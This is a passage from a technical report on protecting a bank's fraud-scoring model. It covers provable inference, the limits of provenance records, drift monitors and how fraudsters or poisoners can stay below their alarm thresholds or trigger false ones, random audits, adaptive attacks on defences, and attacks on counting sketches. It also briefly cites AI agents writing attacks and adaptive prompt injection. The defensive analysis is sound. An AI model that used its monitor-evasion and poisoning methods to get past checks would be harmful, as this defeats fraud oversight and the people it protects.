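Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a model with 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100 processor. With one request at a time, the delay before the first token rose by 9% and throughput fell by about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service operates, the delay rose by 16% but throughput fell by only 3%.

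The customer now has to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. These protections have failed in practice. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel's trusted hardware and used them to fake the evidence that NVIDIA's protected processors are supposed to provide. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is an obstacle for outsiders but not for the hosting company.

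A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the chip. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model, and proves that the answer follows from those weights and the customer's prompt. Much of the proof involves checking large sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck method lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and a provider who cheated has almost no chance of answering every round consistently.

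Checking a proof takes little computation, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took almost 15 minutes. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is meant to reveal substitution by a routing service and tampering with the text on its way to the user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for each token. The other system, described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026), takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096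 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents.

What a proof establishes matters as much as its speed. FlashProve and Sable both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that every machine gets exactly the same result. In Sable, the whole-number version chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. A provider has to serve that version to its customers, or the proof is about a model they aren't using. Solberg points out that FlashProve checks only one token by default, doesn't check random sampling, and accepts an answer that was cut short as a shorter answer. Sable covers the whole reply, but its proofs leak information about the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

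Song's own system leaves the served model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations. If a share σ of the work is bad, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance that a single false proof passes is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. It must be this small because a cheating provider can keep generating proofs in private until one passes. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

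The weakness is that, at the default σ of 0.5, a provider could skip almost half of the work covered by each set of checks and still pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 691 checks instead of 105, and proving then takes 6.6 times as much computation. The most complete tests so far used small models.

If the bank has its own copy of the fraud-scoring model, proofs aren't worth the money, because the bank can recompute some of the scores itself. They are more useful when the provider won't release the weights.

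### Where valid records mislead

None of these schemes can detect false data from an authentic source. If a fraudster plants a "genuine" label by leaving a charge undisputed, or an investigator signs a false verdict, every hash and signature in the chain will still be correct.

A signature does not reveal tampering that happened before signing. If an insider edits the labels at 1 a.m. and the database signs its snapshot at 2 a.m., the edited labels will still pass verification. Having investigators sign each verdict would make that edit detectable, though an investigator may still sign a wrong verdict after being deceived over the telephone.

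The schemes differ more in how they cope with a stolen key and in what they leave outside the chain.

| Scheme | If an attacker steals a key | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing with a long-lived key | Forgeries pass until users reject the key | Usually the training data |
| Sigstore | The key soon expires, and the log shows any misuse | Usually the training data |
| SLSA level 3 | A thief with the platform's key can forge build records | The truth of the data |
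| Bill of materials | An unsigned bill needs no key to forge | Anything nobody listed |
| Dataset hash list | An attacker who can replace an unsigned list needs no key | Pages that nobody hashed |
| Content credentials | Forged media pass until users reject the key | Media without credentials |
| Trusted hardware | A stolen chip key can fake the evidence | Software outside the protected area |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No signing key, but users need the right commitment | Steps the proof omits, such as sampling |

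Sigstore's entry applies only if the attacker steals the temporary key and nothing else. An attacker who takes over the developer's login can request new certificates, and only someone who reads the log carefully would notice.

Resold models are an example of a component outside the chain. Even if a developer signs its model correctly, a customer who reaches it through an undocumented reseller receives no evidence that the answer came from that model. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services, 15 of which were run by individuals who did not transparently disclose who they were. Signed answers would not solve this by themselves because, as Song observes, a receipt comes from the party whose honesty is in question. A false receipt might still be useful as evidence in a dispute.

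### What the records are good for

Even a complete record of where content came from and how it was changed can't prove that the content was sound to begin with. This is a serious limit for a fraud-scoring system, because fraudsters and honest customers supply its data through the same legitimate channels.

Good provenance records make an attack easier to investigate and undo. Suppose a bank's 40 investigators each enter 25 verdicts a day, and after 60 days the bank suspects one of them. If the verdicts are signed, the bank can start by rechecking that investigator's 1,500 instead of possibly having to recheck all 60,000. The records also identify every model trained on the suspect verdicts, so the bank can withdraw the current model and retrain without them. An insider who expects this has more to lose by attacking.

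Removing the false verdicts may not be enough if a tampered scorer has also distorted later labels. The bank can find those labels only if it has recorded which model scored each payment. It can then treat every unexamined "genuine" label from the affected period as unknown and check a sample by hand.

Recovery also depends on keeping the data. NSA accepts that operators may need to delete old material, and privacy law may require it. A bank that has kept only the hashes of its old snapshots can still tell which models were trained on the bad verdicts, but it can't rebuild those models with those verdicts removed.

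## Monitoring a deployed system that the attacker can observe

Provenance records can't show whether fraudsters have changed their habits since the bank approved the model. To find out, the bank has to monitor the model while it runs. The bank can track the error rate on payments whose labels have arrived, the distribution of the inputs, or the model's scores and confidence levels.

Fraudsters can watch the system too, because they learn which payments pass and which cards get blocked. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that most drift detectors, which monitor data for statistical changes, treat those changes as unrelated to the deployed model. An attacker who studies the model can exploit that assumption.

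### Counting errors on labelled payments

In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which many later error monitors build on. It goes through labelled cases in order. After i cases, pᵢ is the share that the model got wrong, and its standard error is

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

The method stores the values of p and s from the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two rules:

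- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2s_min;
- alarm: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

After a warning, the system starts saving cases. If the error rate falls again, it treats the warning as false. If the alarm follows, it trains a new model only on the cases saved since the warning.

Suppose the bank has labels for 10,000 payments a day, made up of all 1,000 frauds and 9,000 genuine payments, and the scorer's only errors are its usual 200 missed frauds. The error rate is 2%, with a standard error of

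√(0.02 × 0.98/10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points.

The alarm level is 2% + 3 × 0.14% = 2.42%. The rule adds a standard error to the measured error rate before comparing it with this level, so the alarm goes off at a measured rate of about 2.27%. If the bank restarts the count each morning and keeps these reference values, the scorer can make 227 errors a day without an alarm and 213 without a warning. A ring could therefore get 27 extra frauds a day past the scorer indefinitely, raising the true miss rate from 20% to 22.7%.

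The original DDM keeps counting instead of restarting, which makes a lasting attack harder to hide. After 100 quiet days, the bank would have a million labelled cases and a standard error of 0.014 points. The same 27 extra misses a day would then set off the alarm after about 12 days. But the long history also dilutes the effect of a sudden attack, so the ring could get about 280 extra frauds through in one day without an alarm.

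These figures depend on a labelled set that is much richer in fraud than a random sample would be.

Gama and colleagues' method performed well in their own tests, cutting a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2% on one artificial dataset with abrupt changes. In those tests, every label arrived immediately and nobody had falsified any.

### When the labels arrive late

An error monitor counts a missed fraud as a correct decision until the cardholder disputes it, so frauds that nobody disputes never appear in the error rate. In the earlier example, a ring switched to €300 payments and raised the number of missed frauds from 200 to 430 a day. If every dispute took 30 days, the ring would get 6,900 extra frauds past the scorer before the first one was counted as an error.

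Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, uses the term "blind period" for the delay before true outcomes are known, and notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. An attacker can choose when this period begins. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, observes that a defence that waits to measure drift always lags behind such an attacker.

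The bank could try to estimate the final number of disputes from the early ones. Suppose 40% of disputes normally arrive within a week, so 80 early disputes imply 200 missed frauds. If the ring picks charges that cardholders tend to notice only on a monthly statement, perhaps 10% of its 240 missed frauds, or 24, produce an early dispute. The other 190 missed frauds produce early disputes at the usual 40% rate, which adds 76 for a total of 100. The bank would then estimate 250 missed frauds when there were 430.

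Investigators' findings provide a faster signal. The scorer still catches a fifth of €300 frauds, so the number investigators confirm each day would rise from about 4 to 64. That increase should be hard to overlook, but it would not occur if all of a fraud ring's payments passed the scorer.

### What inputs and scores cannot reveal

Input monitors need no labels, so they can report a change within minutes. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts payments into bins, for example by amount, and compares the share in each:

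PSI = Σ (c_b − r_b) × ln(c_b/r_b).

Here r_b and c_b are the shares of reference and current payments that fall in bin b. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.2 indicates a significant shift.

The ring's move to €300 payments raises the count in that bin from 20,020 to 20,320, out of about a million payments. This adds roughly 0.000004 to the PSI. A monitor that counted only €300 payments would do better, because 300 extra payments is about twice the typical chance variation in such a count. But the bank would have to know which amounts to watch, and honest spending varies from day to day by more than chance would produce.

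An input monitor receives payments x without their outcomes y. If p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, the monitor's data come from the same distribution as before, so no calculation on them can detect the change, however large the sample. For example, 1,000 identical purchases of game credit might include 10 frauds one month and 100 the next.

Monitoring the model's scores has the same limit, because the model computes them from the inputs. Some tools estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, which works only while its probabilities are correct. After the ring's move, the scorer's probabilities for €300 payments are out of date, so an estimate based on them would be about 20 frauds among 20,320 payments, when there are 320. Solozobov points out that these estimates tend to be too optimistic when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed.

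Solozobov tested monitors of inputs, scores and confidence on 590,540 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days of data, then ran the monitors on five more 30-day periods.

| Artificial change | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Growing noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs and changed labels | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

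In the last case, only 0.2% of payments in the final period were labelled as fraud, and the model's F1 score fell to 0.008. The monitors' readings were necessarily the same as without the change, because Solozobov had not altered anything they measured. The experiment illustrates this limit of monitoring but can't show how often real fraudsters reach it. The monitors' successes were also fairly easy, since the noise pushed one input measure to 13 times the level that already counted as the worst possible.

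Solozobov suggests other signals that the experiment didn't test, such as disagreement between two models. A ring that has learned to beat one model may not beat another with a different design. If both models learned from the same false labels, though, they will probably make the same mistake and agree.

### False alarms without an attacker

A bank that tests its data every day will get false alarms even if nothing changes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, assuming the days are independent. If the bank tests 52 inputs separately, the number Solozobov monitored, it can expect two or three false alarms a day.

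The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 52 inputs, each test may then raise a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods and found that this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect. PSI gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 records. Even a bank with a million payments a day could run into this problem if it monitored small merchants one by one.

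Evidence on DDM's false alarms is mixed. Gama and colleagues ran it on census data that should have contained no drift, and it never raised an alarm. But in *What Changed?* (2026), DDM and a variant called EDDM raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. Another error monitor, Page–Hinkley, avoided false alarms only at a setting that missed every real change in one of the test streams. Error monitors also raised alarms when the inputs had shifted but the relationship between inputs and outcomes had not, so an operator who retrained after each of these alarms would have done so needlessly.

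Some newer tests allow continuous checking. Each works like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If the data haven't changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The operator can therefore check the total at any time and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The version in *What Changed?* gave no false alarms in the paper's tests and took about 20% longer to detect real changes.

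This guarantee covers false alarms only while the data stay the same. An attacker can change the data on purpose to cause an alarm.

### Attacks on the monitors

Many drift detectors compare two windows of time, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that common versions of these detectors miss some real changes, however they measure the difference between the windows. If each window lasts seven days, a fraud ring that commits the same number of frauds every Saturday adds equally to both. The first Saturday would still cause a difference, unless the attack began before the monitoring did or grew slowly enough to look like random variation.

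In simulations, the theory correctly predicted which changes a detector would miss, with one exception. Hinder and colleagues show that combining detectors can leave fewer changes undetected. If the bank used both seven-day and ten-day windows, they would together miss only a pattern that repeated every day. Detectors that look for changes *within* a window don't have this weakness.

A monitor's insensitivity to changes within a window can be useful when those changes are routine. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, one-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. Legitimate card spending also follows a weekly pattern, so a bank has good reason to compare whole weeks.

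Attackers may also want to cause an alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three ways fake drift can do harm. It can make a system adapt to false data, hinder it from adapting to a real change, or use up the budget for expert labels on records that only appear informative.

The researchers tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. In one attack, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. The systems performed acceptably up to 10%, but at higher levels the performance of many came close to random guessing. In the other attack, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 false records, each group forming a consistent pattern. With enough groups, every system using a standard detector did worse than random guessing.

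Even 100 groups make up only 25,000 records, or 2.5% of a stream of a million. A small amount of organised false data therefore did more damage than a much larger amount of scattered errors, as flipping whole clusters of labels did at Sandia. Korycki and Krawczyk measured the accuracy of the whole system, so their results don't separate the harm from badly timed retraining from the harm caused directly by the false records.

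They also built a detector that learns the structure of the data and gives less weight to suspicious records. It held up much better under both attacks, but neither attack was designed to defeat it.

A drift alarm is also a poor guide to which records an attacker has changed. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, alarms from the drift detector EDDM never coincided with the records whose labels the researchers had flipped. When the researchers added noise to the records instead, a few alarms coincided with the altered records.

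Frequent false alarms can help an attacker even if the bank never retrains in response. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alerts or switch them off. They might also raise the threshold. If the bank in the DDM example raised its alarm threshold from three standard errors to four, the ring could get through 40 extra frauds a day instead of 27.

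### Evading a classifier and its monitor together

Malware researchers have tested whether an attacker can fool a classifier and avoid its drift detector at the same time. The two goals sometimes conflict.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assumed that each month human analysts review the 500 files that look least like the training data. To succeed, altered malware had to pass as harmless and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew only a tenth of the training files and had to practise on substitute models.

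Small alterations to Windows malware evaded the classifier about 78% of the time when it was the only defense, and large alterations evaded it up to 100% of the time. When the malware also had to evade a detector called CADE, the success rate could fall as the alterations grew, because CADE measures how far a file lies from the typical file of each class and heavily altered malware resembled neither class.

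Large alterations worked better against another detector, Transcendent, which can use distance from the boundary between the classes. Malware moved far onto the "harmless" side of that boundary looked like a confident classification. Which alterations are risky for the attacker therefore depends on the detector.

Yang and colleagues also tried planting a backdoor through correctly labelled harmless files. Adding more of these files to the training data could make the attack on the classifier and detector together less successful. The detector has to learn to tell the poisoned files apart, and as their number grew, it placed files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones.

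The Windows collection contained only 6,212 files for the month, so the analysts in this study could review a generous 8% of them. The same share of the bank's traffic would be 80,000 payments a day.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, gave the attacker full access to the model and measured how much altering numerical descriptions of files changed the model's scores. They did not build working malware.

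| Attack | Success rate | PSI of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| Large changes | 72.0% | 0.51 |
| Changes up to twice as large, with a strong penalty for moving far from the original | 3.5% | 0.09 |

Attacks with small changes were hard to detect but succeeded only 3% of the time, and some of those successes may be malware that the classifier would have missed anyway. A penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy gave the best compromise between success and detectability. One attack with this penalty succeeded 19.9% of the time with a population stability index (PSI) of 0.200, the usual alarm level. Acharya and Zhang conclude that the penalty makes attacks more detectable, but their results support this mainly for the smallest changes.

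These drift scores probably overstate what a real monitor would detect. Acharya and Zhang compared a set of only altered malware with the same malware before alteration, while a deployed monitor receives scores from a mix of all kinds of files. If altered malware made up 1% of that mix and nothing else changed, the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions would be a hundredth as large.

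### Secret random audits

An attacker who knows exactly what a monitor measures can try to keep that measurement steady. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) suggest hiding from attackers that certain features are informative. An attacker who learns to beat the deployed model then won't know to imitate those features, and the operator can use them to detect the attack and recover. They also caution against relying too much on secrecy, citing the principle that defenders should assume the attacker knows the system.

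Random audits fit that principle. The bank picks payments at random and finds out whether each one was fraudulent, for example by phoning the cardholder. Fraudsters may know about the audits, and even how many payments the bank checks, but they can't know which ones. The bank should choose the payments after they have gone through and keep the list from anyone who could alter the records. Audits also avoid the limit on input monitors, because the bank finds out y instead of guessing it from x.

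If an attack affects a share q of payments, the chance that n random checks include at least one affected payment is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose an attack affects 500 of the day's 1,000,000 payments, so the affected share q is 0.05%. With 5,000 checks, the chance of including at least one affected payment is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. Reaching 95% takes about 6,000 checks. Smaller attacks are much harder to find. If a ring makes only 20 payments a day, 5,000 checks have less than a 10% chance of including one.

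The 40 investigators in the earlier example together handle 1,000 cases a day, so the audit of 5,000 payments would take them five full days. If they checked 200 payments a day instead, they would find the first affected payment after 10 days on average, by which time 5,000 affected payments would have gone through.

The 92% also depends on investigators recognising every bad payment they check. If they recognise only half of them, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.00025)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 71%, and restoring it to 92% takes twice as many checks. A cardholder may not remember a small purchase, and an investigator who has only the payment record may have to rely on the same features that caused the scorer to misclassify the payment.

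Finding one missed fraud may not reveal an attack. The scorer normally misses 200 frauds a day, so 5,000 random checks would find about one even without an attack. If the attack adds 500 missed frauds, the expected number rises to 3.5. If the bank raises an alarm when it finds four or more, it would have a false alarm in about 2% of audits but would detect the attack in only 46%. The 92% figure applies when a single case is conclusive, as when the live score for a payment differs from the score that the approved model gives it. A computer can make that comparison for every payment, so the bank can keep its investigators for questions that only a person can answer.

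The verified payments can also go into the training data and the trusted holdout. If the bank concentrates audits on suspicious merchants, it should still check some payments everywhere, or fraudsters will learn where it never checks. Making audit calls sound like calls about ordinary alerts also helps, so that dishonest customers can't tell them apart.

### Choosing a response

An alarm tells the bank that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause.

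| Cause | Going back to an older model | Retraining on recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers changed their habits | Restores an outdated model | Helps |
| Fraudsters changed their tactics | May restore a model that they already know how to beat | Helps once the labels are right |
| Someone poisoned recent data | Helps if the older model predates the poison | Teaches the poison to the new model |
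| Someone altered the model | Helps if the stored copy is clean | May repeat the effects through distorted labels |
| Chance | Gives up recent improvements for nothing | Wastes effort and may discard useful data |

After an alarm, DDM always retrains using only the cases between the warning and the alarm, which can greatly increase an attacker's influence. Suppose an attacker supplies 250 falsely labelled records among the latest 10,000, or 2.5%. If all 250 arrive among the 1,000 cases between the warning and the alarm, they make up a quarter of the new model's training data. False labels also raise the measured error rate, so the same records can help trigger the retraining.

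The bank is safer treating the alarm as a reason to investigate. It can train a new model but keep using the current one while it compares them on the trusted holdout, looking at old and recent frauds separately. Solozobov describes running a candidate model alongside the live one as standard practice at large payment processors. Keeping older data in the training set limits how much a burst of new records can change the model. Since tests on the holdout may not reveal a backdoor, the bank should also check who supplied the records that arrived just before the alarm.

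Restoring a signed older copy of the model is quick and easy to reverse, so it is a sensible first step if the live model no longer matches the approved one. It makes less sense if the model file is intact and fraudsters have found a weakness, because the older model may have the same weakness.

The ring keeps earning while the bank investigates. Its switch to €300 payments raised its takings by €63,000 a day, so a five-day audit would cost victims €315,000. The bank could reduce this loss by texting cardholders to confirm payments of about €300 before they go through. About 98% of those texts would go to honest customers, inconveniencing about 20,000 people a day. But the replies would stop many of the frauds and provide labels within minutes, mostly from cardholders whom the ring doesn't control.

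## Why defences tested against a fixed attack fail

When a bank blocks one pattern of fraud, the fraudsters using it look for another. A bank choosing between defences therefore needs to know how well each would work against attacks nobody has tried yet, and a test against a fixed attack can't measure that.

Let L(d, a) be the loss when defence d meets attack a. A static evaluation fixes a list of attacks in advance and reports

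S(d) = the largest L(d, a) over the attacks on the list.

A deployed system faces

R(d) = the largest L(d, a) over every attack that the adversary model allows, chosen after the attacker has learned about d.

If the list contains only attacks that the adversary model allows, S(d) is a lower limit on R(d), and it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate. A static test can therefore prove that a defence is weak, but a good result is little evidence that the defence is strong.

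Suppose a bank compares two fraud scorers using a list of two fraud patterns: a single €900 payment and three €300 payments. The table gives assumed figures for the share of frauds each scorer misses.

| Scorer | One €900 payment | Three €300 payments | Nine €100 payments (not on the list) | Worst static result | Worst adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the list | 10% | 15% | 80% | 15% | 80% |
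| Broad | 30% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 40% |

The tuned scorer leads by 20 points on the static test but trails by 40 on the adaptive one. Adding the €100 payments to the list would expose its weakness. But if the bank then tunes the scorer to the longer list, the scorer will have the same weakness against the next pattern that isn't on it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that if the defender changes the defence after a test, the next adaptive attack must account for the change. The paper also recommends choosing the best attack for each input. If one attack gets half of a fraud ring's payments through and another gets the other half, each has a reported success rate of 50%, but a ring that knows which to use for each payment gets them all through.

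### Outlier filters and coordinated poison

A common defence against data poisoning is to remove unusual records before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. Each judged records by a different measure: distance from the centre of their class, distance from their nearest neighbours, how badly a first model fitted them, position along the line between the class centres, or departure from the data's main patterns. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

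The older attacks tested could not get past these filters because the attacks' designers had mostly ignored defences. The new attacks did get past them. Poison equal to 3% of the clean training data, only about 124 emails, raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%. The same proportion of poison raised the error rate on a set of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

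The attacks beat the more sensitive filters by placing poisoned records close together. The nearest-neighbour filter removed records whose fifth-nearest neighbour was far away, which works against a lone odd record. But if an attacker adds ten nearly identical odd records, each has nine close neighbours and passes the filter. Repeating records need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the linear classifiers they studied, copies of two distinct records can do as much damage as any more varied set if the filter accepts a fixed, convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

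Crowding records together doesn't help against filters based on the centre of each class, because a few records hardly move those centres. Against these filters, the attack searched for the most damaging records that the filters would accept. One version first chose a bad model and then looked for records that would make training produce that model. This version reached a 17% error rate on Enron in 27 seconds, while a more direct search took 286 minutes.

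The attacker in these tests had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training method. When the defender used a different loss function or a rougher training method, the filter based on poor fit removed much of the damage. The damage also depended on the dataset. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, one of the attacks barely changed the error rate, which agrees with an earlier proof that two of the filters together protect that dataset.

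An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studied models that predict a number instead of a class. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence, and favoured poisoned data that was hard to detect. The attack got past existing defences, some of which left the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

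### Thirteen defences re-examined

Researchers working on altered images were early to test new defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, although most had already passed an adaptive test by their own designers.

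One defence made a neural network's errors harder to find without removing them. It kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image altered which values survived, so the loss changed abruptly and an attacker who followed its slope made no progress. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on altered images. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random changes to each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

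Another defence added noise to an image and measured how much the network's scores changed. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks are easy to detect this way because their images are either unusually sensitive to noise or classified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The basic version of the detector then caught 17% of attacks. When they also averaged over the noise while designing the images, it caught none.

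A third defence was so random that it misclassified some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

Designers who ran adaptive tests on their defences often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Such an attack is still a fixed attack when used against a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one must be designed for a specific defence.

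That conclusion is now less secure. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published image defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. Another broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching but only 13% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because agents have improved a lot since then. Making adaptive attacks easier to write would help defenders test their systems, but it would also help attackers.

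### Recent measurements of the gap

Adaptive testing is still far from universal. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that about 58% of 183 papers on backdoor defences considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). They write in their introduction that such tests "almost never" happen, which is hard to reconcile with their own count. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dated from 2021.

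Abad and colleagues also reran some of the defences. On ImageNet photographs, only one of them kept the backdoor's success rate at 1% or less while preserving most of the model's accuracy. Over 73% of the defences in the review had been tested on small, simple images, so a good result in one static test may not even predict the result of another on harder data.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested attacks on Android malware detectors that judge apps by lists of features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. Against detectors without built-in protection, an attacker who chose the pieces at random, knowing nothing about the detector's features, evaded detection 62.3% of the time on average. An attacker who knew the model and always chose the most effective piece succeeded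 96.4% of the time. A test with random additions would therefore have understated the worst case by 34 percentage points.

Privacy defences can also look stronger than they are when tested only against a fixed attack. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measured how well an attacker could tell whether particular data had been used in training. Its measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Removing the most revealing tokens seemed to work, since a naive attacker scored only 0.548. An attacker who knew about the removal and looked for a different clue scored 0.694. Another defence held the adaptive attacker to about 0.591, but only by removing roughly 115,000 tokens.

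Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it exposed to others. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training designed around attacks on images did not carry over to malware detectors. Adaptive attacks can also be simple. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports one that needed no optimisation to get past a layered defence for language models that look up documents before answering. For AI agents that read untrusted text, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the worst attack success rate averaged 15.8 percentage points higher in adaptive tests than in static ones, although the adaptive tests used a smaller set of especially vulnerable cases.

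### Counting algorithms under attack

The same failure occurs in systems that do not learn from data. A bank or website may want to count the different devices that have contacted it without storing a list of them. HyperLogLog, a popular counting method, can do this with a couple of kilobytes of memory.

The method starts by hashing each device's identifier into a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for that device. The first few bits assign the device to one of, say, 2,048 registers. The method then counts the zeros before the first 1 in the remaining bits, and the register stores the longest run of zeros so far. A run of at least ten zeros occurs about once in 1,024 devices, so long runs suggest that many different devices have appeared. A device that comes back changes nothing, because its string is the same. With m registers, the typical error is about 1.04/√m, or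 2.3% for 2,048 registers.

That error rate assumes that nobody chose the devices based on how their identifiers hash. Suppose the counter restarts from zero each day with the same hash, and an attacker can read the count after every request. On Monday, the attacker sends 1,000,000 invented device identifiers to an otherwise unused counter and notes which ones change the count, about 10,500 on average.

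On Tuesday, the attacker sends only those 10,500, which leave every register as the full million did, so the counter again reports about 1,000,000 devices. On Wednesday, the attacker sends only the other 989,500, and the counter reports about 420,000. A dishonest website could use Tuesday's method to exaggerate its audience, and a fraud ring could use Wednesday's to hide how many devices it controls. The attacker does not need to know the hash function, because they can learn enough about it from the counts the counter reports.

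Without the daily restart, a secret hash would give good protection, because old devices would change nothing and each new device would get an unpredictable string. Other statistics don't have this advantage.

For instance, a network operator might track the sum of the squared request counts, Σfᵢ², which is high when a few sources dominate the traffic. A simple method gives each source i a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and keeps one running total:

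T = Σ sᵢfᵢ.

The estimate is T², which is correct on average because the random signs make the cross terms cancel.

An attacker first sends ten requests from one source. T is then 10 or −10, and the estimate of 100 is correct. The attacker then sends one request from a new source. If the estimate rises to 121, the new source has the same sign as the first, and the attacker moves on to another source. If it falls to 81, the signs are opposite, and the attacker sends a second request from that source. Suppose the attacker does this with 20 new sources whose signs alternately match and oppose the first source's. The size of T is then 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, so the estimate is 0, but the true value is 100 + 10 × 1² + 10 × 2² = 150.

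Practical versions combine many such totals, which lengthens the attack but doesn't prevent it. Hardt and Woodruff (2013), in *How Robust Are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved this for all linear sketches, which are summaries made of weighted totals. An attacker who sees the answers can find inputs for which the estimate of Σfᵢ² is wrong by any chosen factor. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the sketch, and the result holds even for sketches almost as large as the data. HyperLogLog isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

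*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes a repair. The operator runs several independent copies of the algorithm on the same data but publishes a rounded answer from only one. The published answer stays the same until that copy's estimate has moved by a factor of about 1 + ε. The operator then publishes a new answer, retires the copy and switches to the next. The attacker can't have tailored the data to the new copy, because no earlier answer depended on it.

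The cost is memory. A count that only grows, from 1 to n, can increase by a factor of 1 + ε at most

ln n ÷ ln(1 + ε)

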